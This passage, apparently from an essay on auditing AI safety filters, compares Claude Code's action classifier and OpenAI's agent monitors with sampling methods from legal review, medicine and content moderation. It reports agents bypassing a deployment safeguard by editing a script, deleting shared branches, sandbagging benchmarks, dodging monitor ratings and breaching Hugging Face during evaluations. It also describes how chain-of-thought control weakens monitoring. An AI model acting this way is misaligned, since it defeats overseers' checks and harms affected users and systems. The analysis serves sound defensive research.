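The same choice arises inside a single classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes*, by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (September 2025). Their *truncated polynomial classifier* starts with an ordinary probe's weighted sum of the activations *x* and can add further terms for combinations of them:

*z* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + …

The classifier computes these terms in order. When used as a cascade, it stops after the simplest terms if the answer looks clear and computes more only for ambiguous inputs. Oldfield and colleagues tested it on two large sets of safety data and four models with up to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat probes of the same size built from small neural networks.

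Stopping early saves computation but can skip a term that would change the result. Suppose two features are harmless separately and dangerous together. An input containing both might score −3 on the simple terms, while the term for the combination would add 6 and bring the score to +3. A cascade that stops at any score below −2 clears the input without computing that term, whereas one that stops only below −4 continues and catches it.

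## Coding agents: screening each action or reading the whole record

A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in a single task, and commands that are harmless individually can also add up to something dangerous. Anthropic checks each risky command before Claude Code, its coding agent, can run it. OpenAI has a strong model read the full record of what its agents did. Checking each command can prevent harm, but the filter may lack the context to recognise it. A model that reads the full record has that context, but may detect the harm only after the command has run.

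### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that misunderstand an instruction or go too far in trying to help. Once, at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server.

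Fixed rules first allow any tool that can't change anything, such as a file search, and any edit to a file in the project's own folder. Most actions get no further check. The rest, including shell commands and web requests, go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is told to lean towards blocking and answers only yes or no. If it would block the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

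Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving. It also strips out the results of commands, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without this material, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried leaving the material in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

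| Test | Items | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first stage flagged, even though both stages use the same model. Removing these false alarms matters in long tasks because Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 screened actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both.

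The second stage also causes most of the known misses. Of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the first stage missed 18 and the second wrongly cleared another 39. Of the 52 real cases, the first stage missed three or four and the second wrongly cleared five or six more. A better second stage would therefore catch more of the real cases, but at most the 93% or so that the first stage flags. According to Anthropic, in the misses its staff examined, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

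The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is more informative than the synthetic result, but it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test excluded overeager actions that nobody noticed. The table also doesn't measure what the fixed rules let through. If the agent edits a project file and removes a security check that the program needs, no classifier reviews the edit. Anthropic reasons that people can inspect such edits through version control, but this only helps if someone does inspect them.

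### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

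The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Had they reviewed everything that auto mode passed, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and classifier tended to miss the same ones. (Researchers can also use this kind of overlap to estimate an unknown total, but here they had planted the commands and knew it.)

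The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that fatigue was a major factor.

Anthropic also compared real sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But both groups came from sessions that another safety filter had already flagged, so neither figure includes harm that filter missed.

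The most useful result for designing a filter came from Apollo Research, a safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. For example, the classifier's input now includes whether the destination of an upload is public or private. A command that is routine when the destination is private can leak a company's code when it is public, and more reasoning about the command alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

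### When a "safe" verdict ends the review

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of defences for agents, including a three-tier check on each tool call (a command or other action the agent requests). A rule engine first gives each call a risk score from 0 to 1, then approves calls below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.7 or above. A language model judges the rest as "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". Only "uncertain" calls reach the third tier, where the model considers whether the call came from the user's wishes or from instructions an attacker planted.

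The middle-tier judge receives the call and a task description cut to 500 characters, or about 80 words. When the agent's earlier reasoning is available, the judge also gets the last five steps. The third tier gets up to 1,000 characters, but a "safe" verdict from the middle tier ends the review.

Suppose a user's instructions begin with 100 words of background and then forbid any change to the customer database. Fifty steps later, the agent issues a command that changes it. The judge receives the background, the recent steps and the command, but not the prohibition. The command looks ordinary, so the judge answers "safe". The third tier would have received the prohibition, but the missing sentence can't prompt the judge to answer "uncertain". The cases in which missing text matters most therefore won't reliably reach the tier that has more of it.

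SafeHarness also counts violations over the last 20 actions. If more than 30% of those actions involved a violation, the rule engine can no longer approve anything by itself, and every call goes at least to the judge. Lin and colleagues argue that a series of borderline actions, each of which might pass alone, would therefore trigger a stronger response. But the count rises only when some part of the system blocks or flags something, so a series of actions that all pass leaves it at zero.

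On 200 tasks with simulated tools, tested with and without attacks, the system as a whole lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour for one type of agent from 51% to 29%, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks. These results cover all the defences together, so they don't show how many harmful calls each tier approved.

### Harm that no single step reveals

A case from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which replayed employees' past coding tasks, shows how two ordinary steps can combine into an attempt to bypass a safeguard. The user had asked the agent to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch, but the safeguard allowed deployment only from the project's main branch. According to OpenAI, Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and then tried to deploy the changes.

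Coding agents routinely edit scripts, and the user had asked for the deployment. The sequence is dangerous because the first step disabled the protection against the second, so the filter has to account for how the steps are related. A filter that scores each step separately might give them 0.1 and 0.2, both below a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would escalate many ordinary edits. Adding up the scores wouldn't work either, since 200 harmless steps at 0.05 each would total 10, compared with 0.3 for the two that matter.

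Auto mode can screen actions better than a filter that reads a single step, because its classifier also receives the agent's earlier commands. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. Anthropic adds further checks when one agent delegates work to another, because the first agent's orders would look like the user's to a classifier that reads only the second agent's record. It checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's full history of actions when the second agent reports back.

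Even the complete record of one session may not reveal misuse. OpenAI notes in its assessment of cybersecurity risks that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to do something harmful.

### A strong model as the first stage

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received everything the agent had read and done, along with the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI had not yet detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming.

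A monitor with this much context could connect the edited script to the deployment that followed. But the monitor, a strong model, is now the first stage of review, because people at OpenAI review only what it sends them. If it judges a dangerous session harmless, no person will review that session.

The monitor's severity rating acts as another threshold. In the system that OpenAI described in September, the security team gets paged only for alerts with the highest rating, and lower-rated alerts get less urgent attention. OpenAI tested the system by instructing Astra to sabotage copies of company services, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest rating.

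The monitor also has layers. OpenAI tested the first, which is meant to have higher recall than the second, on models it had told to underperform on purpose. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first layer caught almost none of this deliberate underperformance. On an internal programming test, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate failures, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection.

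A deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, so the whole record helps only if it contains some sign of intent. Other harms are much easier to see. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor with the whole record caught every successful attack.

People can also fail to act on a warning when the first stage has worked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI let the run continue and took the affected internal service offline only after the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

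### Matching every employee report

As evidence that its monitor worked, OpenAI said in March that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, and more. One reader objected that this was a weak test because it didn't include behaviour designed to escape detection.

Comparing a monitor's catches with employees' reports is a weak test of the monitor, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. Employees report what they notice, such as missing files or a strange message, and a monitor will probably find the same things easy to spot. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents leave obvious traces. The monitor catches all 40 and 12 of the other 60, while employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor has matched every report, but its recall is only 52%. If 30 reports were a random sample of all incidents, matching every one would show with 95% confidence that the monitor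 misses fewer than about 10% of incidents, but nothing about how employees come across incidents makes their reports a random sample.

A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that an agent would first have to work out how to escape detection. The researcher expected the monitor to catch this planning, because current models seemed unable to control their chains of thought, and added that testing the monitor against deliberate attempts to defeat it was now a high priority.

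That answer was reasonable in March, but it depends on models having little control over their chains of thought, and newer models have more. OpenAI measures how often a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra also tends to write shorter chains of thought that reveal less. OpenAI says that if the trend continues, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The news site Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, as saying that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now".

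The change also makes the monitor's statistics harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra may well behave better. In the hardest decoy tests, with no instruction to attack, Astra never attacked, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55% of attempts. But the monitor relies on the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

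### The traffic that nobody monitored

OpenAI explained that the unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1% of the total, came mainly from custom-built or local setups. Its small share is a poor reason to ignore it, because people build such setups for unusual work and the setups may lack other standard protections. If incidents were as common there as elsewhere, the unmonitored traffic would contain less than 0.1% of them. If they were 100 times as common, it would contain up to about 9%. Reviewing the monitored traffic can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the unmonitored traffic isn't a random sample and its incident rate may differ.

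The percentage also depends on what OpenAI counts as internal coding traffic. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Hugging Face incident happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, which the March figure apparently did not include. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including evaluations and training runs.

### The monitor for customers

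When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added a similar monitor for customers, separate from the one that looks for user misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a system of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop unauthorised activity. How much the monitor can do depends on how the customer connects to Astra. Most software connects through an API, an interface for developers, and OpenAI offers more than one.

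| Connection | Does the monitor run? | Can it follow a whole conversation and pause it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with saved reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | Yes, but a stopped conversation can't resume |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes | No, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

In the third case, the monitor reads each request but can't join them into one record, so harm spread over several requests again becomes hard to detect. The gap in the last row is probably less serious than it looks. OpenAI leaves that interface out because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, so Astra presumably can't act as an agent there at all.

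The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for a verdict. This avoids slowing every task, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. OpenAI says it set the thresholds conservatively, but that the monitor may still miss misaligned behaviour and harmful actions can occur before it steps in. OpenAI doesn't publish the monitor's miss rate on customers' traffic.

When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review what the agent did and decide whether to continue. The final reviewer is then someone who wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's more recent figures, which suggests that users may not be strict reviewers. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people may well take a rare pause more seriously than frequent routine requests.

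## Legal document review: estimating what the search missed

Lawyers had to estimate what a first-stage filter missed long before AI companies did. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to a list of written requests. A company's email and files may run to millions of documents, so its lawyers use software to choose which ones people will read, and nobody reads the rest. The other side has good reason to suspect that the unread documents include something damaging, and it can ask the court to require evidence that the search missed few relevant documents.

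For years, the software was a keyword search. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Across 51 requests, they had found an average of 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so they could not tell from the results how much they had missed.

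Most large cases now use *technology-assisted review*. People label some documents, a program learns from the labels and ranks the others, and people read down the ranking until relevant documents become scarce. The documents left unread are the discard pile. Some lawyers still run a keyword search first to reduce the collection. Grossman and Cormack advise against this because an extra stage lowers overall recall. If every stage has 85% recall, for example, adding a third stage lowers overall recall from 72% to 61%.

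### The elusion test

In an *elusion test*, people review a random sample of the discard pile. The share of the sample that is relevant is an estimate of the elusion rate, *E*. If the review found *F* relevant documents and discarded *D* documents unread, then

recall = *F* ÷ (*F* + *E* × *D*).

As the opening section explained, a low elusion rate means little without a count such as *F*.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example. Lawyers read 50,000 of 150,000 documents, find 4,000 relevant ones and discard the 100,000 they didn't read. They then sample 383 of the discarded documents and find that five are relevant. With 95% confidence, the elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is between 0.4% and 3%. The review therefore missed between 400 and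 3,000 relevant documents, and its recall (the share of all relevant documents it found) is between 57% and 91%. If the lawyers had found 30,000 relevant documents instead of 4,000, the same sample result would have put recall between 91% and 99%.

The number 383 came from a sample-size calculator set to a 5% margin of error. That margin is five percentage points of the whole discard pile, or 5,000 documents, which is more than the lawyers had found. A better approach is to start from the lowest acceptable recall. If that is 75%, the 4,000 documents they found must be at least 75% of all the relevant ones, so the review can have missed at most 1,333, an elusion rate of 1.33%. A sample of 1,078 can rule out a higher rate if no more than seven of the sampled documents are relevant.

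In the example, three of the sampled documents are relevant. The elusion rate is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the review missed between 60 and 810 documents, and its recall is between 83% and 99%. The best single estimate is 278 missed documents and 94% recall. The recall range is still wide, but all of it is above 75%.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The range from 0.06% to 0.81% is an *exact binomial interval* (or Clopper-Pearson interval). If the true elusion rate were 0.81%, a sample of 1,078 would contain three or fewer relevant documents only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.06%, the sample would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. The more familiar method, which draws a symmetrical bell curve around the observed rate of 0.28%, works badly for such small counts. Here it would give a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 0.59%.

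When the sample contains no relevant documents, the calculation is simple. If the elusion rate is *E*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* documents is (1 − *E*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *E* ≈ 3/*n*, the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects. For example, if none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, but also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

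The rule of three gives only an upper limit and puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/*n*. This is why Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23% for a sample of 1,600 with no relevant documents, while the rule of three gives 0.19%.

Even 0.19% of a large set can be many exchanges. In the invented chat service from the opening section, the first stage escalated 90 harmful exchanges and passed 945,000 exchanges. If auditors read 1,600 of the passed exchanges and found nothing harmful, the first stage could still have missed about 1,770 harmful ones, and its recall could be as low as 5%.

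### Why small samples look good

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 more among the 100,000 documents it doesn't retrieve. Its true recall is 25%, but if reviewers sample 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the unretrieved documents, their estimates of recall will average 31%.

The estimates are too high on average because finding too few relevant documents in the sample raises estimated recall more than finding too many lowers it. The sample from the unretrieved pile should contain about three relevant documents. If it contains five, estimated recall falls to about 17%, but if it contains one, the estimate rises to about 50%. If it contains none, which happens about 5% of the time, the estimate is 100%.

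A smaller sample is more likely to contain no relevant documents. If the reviewers took ten documents from the unretrieved pile, they would report perfect recall about three times in four. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a "perverse incentive" to sample less. Reporting an interval removes most of that incentive, because finding no relevant documents in a sample of ten is compatible with an elusion rate of 31% and a recall of 3%.

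When both piles have been sampled, an interval for recall is harder to calculate than one for the elusion rate, because the number of relevant documents found is also uncertain. Webber tested nine methods of calculating it. In simulations of large lawsuits, the usual bell-curve method produced "95%" intervals that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 research competition, it gave an upper limit of 107%.

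Webber recommends a method that uses the sample to calculate the probability of every possible number of relevant documents in each pile. It then draws one number for each pile at random according to those probabilities, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the simulated lawsuits, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. For the team in the competition, the method gave an interval of 45% to 93%. Webber also found that taking about 80% of the sample from the unretrieved pile usually made the interval nearly as narrow as possible.

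### The cost when relevant documents are rare

In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm (2017) calculates how many documents reviewers must read to measure recall directly. They read documents at random from the whole collection until they have 400 relevant ones, then check how many of those the search had found. This gives recall to within about five percentage points. The number they have to read is about 400 divided by the base rate, so about 4,000 documents if 10% are relevant and about 40,000 if 1% are. For the chat service, where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, it would be four million exchanges, or four months of traffic.

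A much cheaper option is *accept-on-zero* testing, which approves a search if a sample of the discard pile contains nothing relevant. Ruling out recall below 70% takes a sample of about 12 divided by the base rate, or 1,200 documents when 1% are relevant. But most good searches fail this test. With 90% recall, a sample of that size contains one relevant document on average, and the search passes only 29% of the time. A search needs about 94% recall to have an even chance of passing. Lawyers whose search fails can't keep drawing new samples until one passes, because a bad search would eventually pass too.

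Dimm instead plans for several stages from the start. For a passing mark of 75%, reviewers first collect 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it had found at least 24 of them and reject it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise, they continue to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400, with narrower limits each time. Dimm chose the limits so that the whole procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with recall below 70%, or of rejecting one with recall above 80%. For a search with 90% recall, reviewers need about 50 relevant documents on average. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reading about 5,000 documents instead of 40,000.

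### Knowing when to stop

Repeated testing is also a problem when lawyers use a sample to decide when to stop reading. A common practice is to label a random sample in advance, check after each batch what share of the sample's relevant documents the review has reached, and stop once that share meets the goal. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that reviews stopped this way fall short of the goal on average. With ten relevant documents in the sample and a goal of 50%, the review stops when it reaches the fifth. By then, it has found an average of only 45% of all the relevant documents.

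Their own rule requires the review to find more of the sample than the goal alone would suggest. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the requirements include:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Average recall when it stops | Documents read to collect the sample, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
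| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

The first row is easy to check. If a review has found only 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that it found all 14 in the sample is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, just within the 5% the rule allows. Cormack and Grossman (2016) gave an earlier rule of the same kind in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*. It requires a review to find all of ten randomly chosen relevant documents, which gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 70%. Lewis and colleagues calculate that nine would be enough.

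A larger sample takes more work to collect but lets the review stop sooner. This usually saves work overall, because the last relevant documents tend to be far down the ranking. Lewis and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of nine categories of news articles. In one category, the most laborious trial with 14 relevant documents in the sample took 14 times as much work as the most laborious trial with 30. The smallest sample was best for a category that the program learned very quickly. That category made up only 0.24% of the articles, so finding each relevant article for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

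The rule also applies to choosing a classifier's threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 80% of a labelled sample, then reports 80% recall, makes the same mistake as the lawyers. With 158 harmful examples, the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the classifier catches 135, or 85%. The guarantee holds only if the examples are a random sample of the harmful traffic, and a collection of red-team attacks is not a random sample.

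### Mistakes in the documents that people read

The elusion formula assumes that people judged every document they read correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this can matter, using an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled for checking | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
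| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and treats the 250,000 as correct, giving a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had seen and rejected most of the lost documents.

This example is extreme, since 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were relevant, and its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article also reports large gaps in real reviews. In a 2024 study using 169,000 documents, an elusion test gave recall estimates of 94% and 91% in two instances, while sampling all three piles gave 65% and 55%. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample contained nothing relevant, which implied 100% recall. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection,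 without knowing how the process had treated each document, estimated recall at 64%. Courts in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices have rejected plans to use an elusion sample alone.

An audit of a two-stage monitor can have the same weakness. In the chat service, even a perfect audit of the passed traffic would find only the ten harmful exchanges there and miss the nine that the second stage wrongly cleared. The operator would calculate recall as 81 ÷ 91, or 89%, when it is really 81%.

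Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked irrelevant and 1,600 that nobody read. The unread pile gets the largest sample because relevant documents are rarest there. If the lawyers ran a keyword search first, they should add another 1,600 from the documents it excluded. The lawyers should then shuffle the samples together and give them to an independent reviewer, who can't tell which pile a document came from.

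### The same correction in medicine

Medical researchers face this problem, the verification bias described in the opening section, when only people who test positive get the definitive test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that needs the definitive result for at least some of the people who tested negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer, some of whom then have a biopsy:

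| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. Begg and Greenes assume that among patients with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who did not. That gives an estimated 117 cancers, of which the scan detected 67, for a corrected sensitivity of 57%. The calculation for patients with normal scans is the same as multiplying an elusion rate by the size of the discard pile.

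The correction works only if nothing besides the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer would probably be more common among them than among the other 360, so the corrected sensitivity would be too low. A chat service would have the same problem if it checked only the passed exchanges that users had complained about.

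The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer, it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. A 2004 study of a cervical cancer test did report a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because the definitive examination found no missed cases among the women it covered. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to about 70%.

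### When the auditor is wrong

All these methods treat the person who checks the sample as infallible, but relevance is partly a matter of opinion. According to Grossman and Cormack, when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other marked as relevant. A very good review can therefore have a measured recall of only 70%.

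When relevant documents are rare, false positives do the most obvious damage. Suppose an auditor recognises a share *s* of the relevant documents in a sample and wrongly marks a share *f* of the irrelevant ones as relevant. The measured elusion rate will be about

*E* × *s* + (1 − *E*) × *f*.

The sample of 1,078 documents contained three relevant ones. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly mark about 11 more as relevant, which would raise the estimate of missed documents from 278 to about 1,300 and lower estimated recall from 94% to about 75%. In the traffic that the chat service's filter passed, one exchange in 94,500 is harmful, so an auditor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 95 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

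A second reviewer can correct most of these errors by checking the usually short list of documents the auditor flags. It's much harder to correct for relevant documents that the auditor fails to recognise. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, finding nothing in *n* documents puts the upper bound on the elusion rate at about 4.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Webber suggests having a more authoritative reviewer recheck some of the labels to estimate the error rates. But measuring the share of relevant documents the auditor recognises requires finding the ones the auditor marked irrelevant, and these are even rarer among the documents marked irrelevant than relevant documents were in the original discard pile.

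An auditor may also judge documents less accurately in a discard pile than elsewhere. Someone who knows that the software has rejected every document in the sample, and has just read several hundred irrelevant ones, may well mark a borderline document irrelevant too. In an accept-on-zero test, that one decision can turn a fail into a pass. Dimm notes that when the sample comes only from the discard pile, wrongly marking documents irrelevant always makes the search look better. When the sample comes from the whole collection, the auditor also makes this mistake on documents that the search found, so the errors partly cancel out. Grossman and Cormack's shuffled samples have the same advantage, and they also keep the auditor from knowing what answer to expect.

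Grossman and Cormack also propose giving the same sample to a second, equally qualified team. The first team's labels serve as the standard, and the second team's recall against that standard shows how well careful people do. If the original review's recall is at least as high, the review was probably as good as having people read everything. When they wrote in 2020, nobody had used this method to validate a review.

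## Sampling the traffic a monitor passed

Lawyers usually sample a discard pile once, near the end of a search. Large social media platforms continually sample what users saw, whether or not a filter flagged it, and reviewers look for material that breaks the rules. This works well when violations are fairly common, but it is much harder for a chat service with ten harmful exchanges among the 945,000 its filter passed.

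### What the platforms measure

YouTube publishes a *violative view rate*, the share of views that went to videos it should have removed. To estimate it, YouTube samples videos that people watched and sends them to human reviewers. When YouTube (2021) first released the figure, it was 0.16–0.18%, down more than 70% since 2017. According to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Google hired the academic Arnold Barnett to review the method, and he called it "thoroughly sensible".

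Meta calls its version *prevalence*. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook were of content that broke its rules on nudity, and 0.20–0.21% were of content that broke its rules on violent and graphic material. Facebook (2021) explained that it prefers this measure to the share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it. That share was by then more than 97%, but it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

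Both companies count views, so one post that a million people saw counts for more than a thousand posts that nobody saw. As Meta's *Prevalence* explains, the figure also includes views of posts that the company later removed, so it depends on both how fast the filters work and what they miss. For very rare violations, Meta's samples contain too few examples to estimate a rate, so the company publishes only an upper limit.

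The published rate can change even when users see the same amount of harmful material. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if the rules expand, and YouTube reported a slight increase after it tightened its gambling policy in early 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to better training and new procedures for the people who label the samples. Meta also said then that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. In the first of these, the reported rate for nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the new way of measuring could explain part of the fall.

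The method also needs a rule that reviewers can apply. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it can't give prevalence figures for misinformation the way it does for content that breaks its Community Standards.

A sample of 10,000 YouTube views would have contained about 17 violations at the 2021 rate. In the chat service from the opening section, 19 harmful exchanges in a million get through, ten because the first stage passes them and nine because the second stage wrongly clears them. A sample of 10,000 exchanges would have about a one in six chance of containing at least one of the 19.

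### Auditing 945,000 passed exchanges

Suppose the chat service can carefully review 5,000 passed exchanges. If the auditors choose them completely at random, they would find 0.05 harmful ones on average. About 19 audits in 20 would find none, and auditors who found one would estimate 189 misses in total.

The first stage has already scored every exchange, so the auditors can use the scores to decide where to look. Suppose they split the passed exchanges into three groups, or *strata*, and read most heavily among those that came closest to escalation:

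| First-stage score | Exchanges | Harmful | Reviews | Expected finds | Exchanges that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,450 | 7 | 3,000 | 2.2 | 3.15 |
| Next 9% | 85,050 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Bottom 90% | 850,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 850 |

With the same 5,000 reviews, the auditors now find about two harmful exchanges, roughly 40 times as many as before. They learn what the filter tends to miss and get real examples for retraining it. If they find two in the top group and none elsewhere, they will estimate about six misses in total (2 × 3.15).

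That estimate is reasonable for the top group, but the auditors have learned very little about the bottom one. They found nothing in 1,000 reviews there, but by the rule of three the group could still contain up to about 2,550 misses, which would put first-stage recall at about 3%. A completely random sample would have placed 4,500 reviews in the bottom group, and finding nothing in those would have lowered the limit to 567. Sampling by score finds near misses with few reviews, but most of the uncertainty is about the exchanges the filter scored lowest. Ruling out ten or more misses in the bottom group would take about 220,000 reviews.

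If the top group contains seven of the ten misses, the operator should lower the threshold and escalate the whole group, which would add only 17% to the second stage's work. The scores here rank the misses much better than the scores in the opening section did, where escalating another 55,000 exchanges recovered only five misses. The three remaining misses would then be in the groups that this audit examined least.

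### Weighting each find

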